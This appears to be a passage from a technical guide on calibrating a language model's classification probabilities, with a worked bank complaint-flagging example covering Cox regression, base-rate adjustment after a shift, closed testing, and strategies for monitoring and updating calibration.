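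Some shifts raise the error rate far more than the average shift does. Iqbal and colleagues set a confidence threshold that accepted about 80% of cases before the shift, then measured how much the error rate among accepted cases rose afterwards. Averaged over 200 shifts, the rise was at most 2.3 percentage points for any model and task, but the largest rise in a single shift was 35 points, and the largest for Jev was 22. A user faces only one shift, and so should recheck any threshold on new cases. Even these results are probably optimistic, because the researchers created the shifts by resampling, which guarantees that each class contains the same kinds of cases before and after the shift.

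### A worked diagnosis

Suppose the bank uses a language model to flag complaints. Its staff average over both orders of the two options and remove the response bias with a neutral input. They then label 1,000 recent messages, of which 100 are complaints, and fit Cox's regression line to the model's log-odds. The intercept is −2.20 and the slope is 0.50, both with narrow confidence intervals.

The slope shows that the model's log-odds are twice as large as they should be, so it needs a temperature of 2. The intercept equals the log-odds of 10%, so the base rate fully explains it and there is no sign of a remaining response bias. If the intercept had been −2.70, the extra −0.50 would have pointed to a bias towards "complaint" of 1.0 on the raw scale (0.50 times the temperature), and the staff would have had reason to distrust the neutral input.

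If the bank only wanted to sort a balanced test set, it could stop at the bias correction. But it wants to send likely complaints to a specialist team, and the cut-off depends on how often a flagged message really is one. It therefore applies both fitted numbers:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.20 + 0.50\,x$$

After correction, a message that the model gives a probability of 94% has a probability of 31%, and one that it gives 50% has 10%. The staff check the corrected probabilities on another few hundred labelled messages.

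With fewer labels, the slope may be too uncertain to justify changing it. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes closed testing, a method for deciding whether to keep the model, refit the intercept, refit the intercept and slope, or refit the whole model. It uses a series of likelihood-ratio tests to select the simplest option that fits about as well as the full refit. A bank that can't retrain its language model would use only the first three options, and would try a new prompt if none of them worked.

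After the outage, the average corrected prediction rises from 10% to 22%. Without any new labels, EM estimates that 40% of the messages are now complaints. The average prediction is lower because each prediction is still based on a complaint rate of 10%. The staff add 1.79, the difference in log-odds between 40% and 10%, to the log-odds of each prediction, which moves the message at 31% to 73%.

The staff still need to label a sample of the new messages, because they can't tell from unlabelled ones whether complaints have become more common or ordinary messages have started to look like complaints. If only the base rate changed, a new regression on the predictions from before this adjustment should give an intercept near 1.79 and a slope near 1. A slope of 0.6 would mean the evidence has become less informative, so the staff should refit the slope and offset together. If complaints no longer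 score higher than other messages, refitting won't help, and they need a better prompt or another model.

A fitted slope and offset, like a response-bias offset, stop being valid as soon as the model, the prompt or the type of input changes. Other changes happen gradually. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* lists shifts in patients' characteristics, disease prevalence, health policy and how staff take measurements. Its example is EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying after heart surgery, which soon became outdated because patients' outcomes improved so fast.

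Without labels, the warning signs are a drift in the average prediction or in the share of cases above the cut-off. A user who has labels can repeat the regression on the corrected probabilities and check whether the intercept has moved away from 0 or the slope away from 1. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival for hospitalized COVID-19 patients* describes an automated check that measured calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, repeated this after every 500 new ones, and updated the model only when the error passed a threshold.

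Updating on a fixed schedule is simpler, but it often changes a correction that still works. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that closed testing led to fewer updates than any strategy that always updated, whatever the interval between checks.
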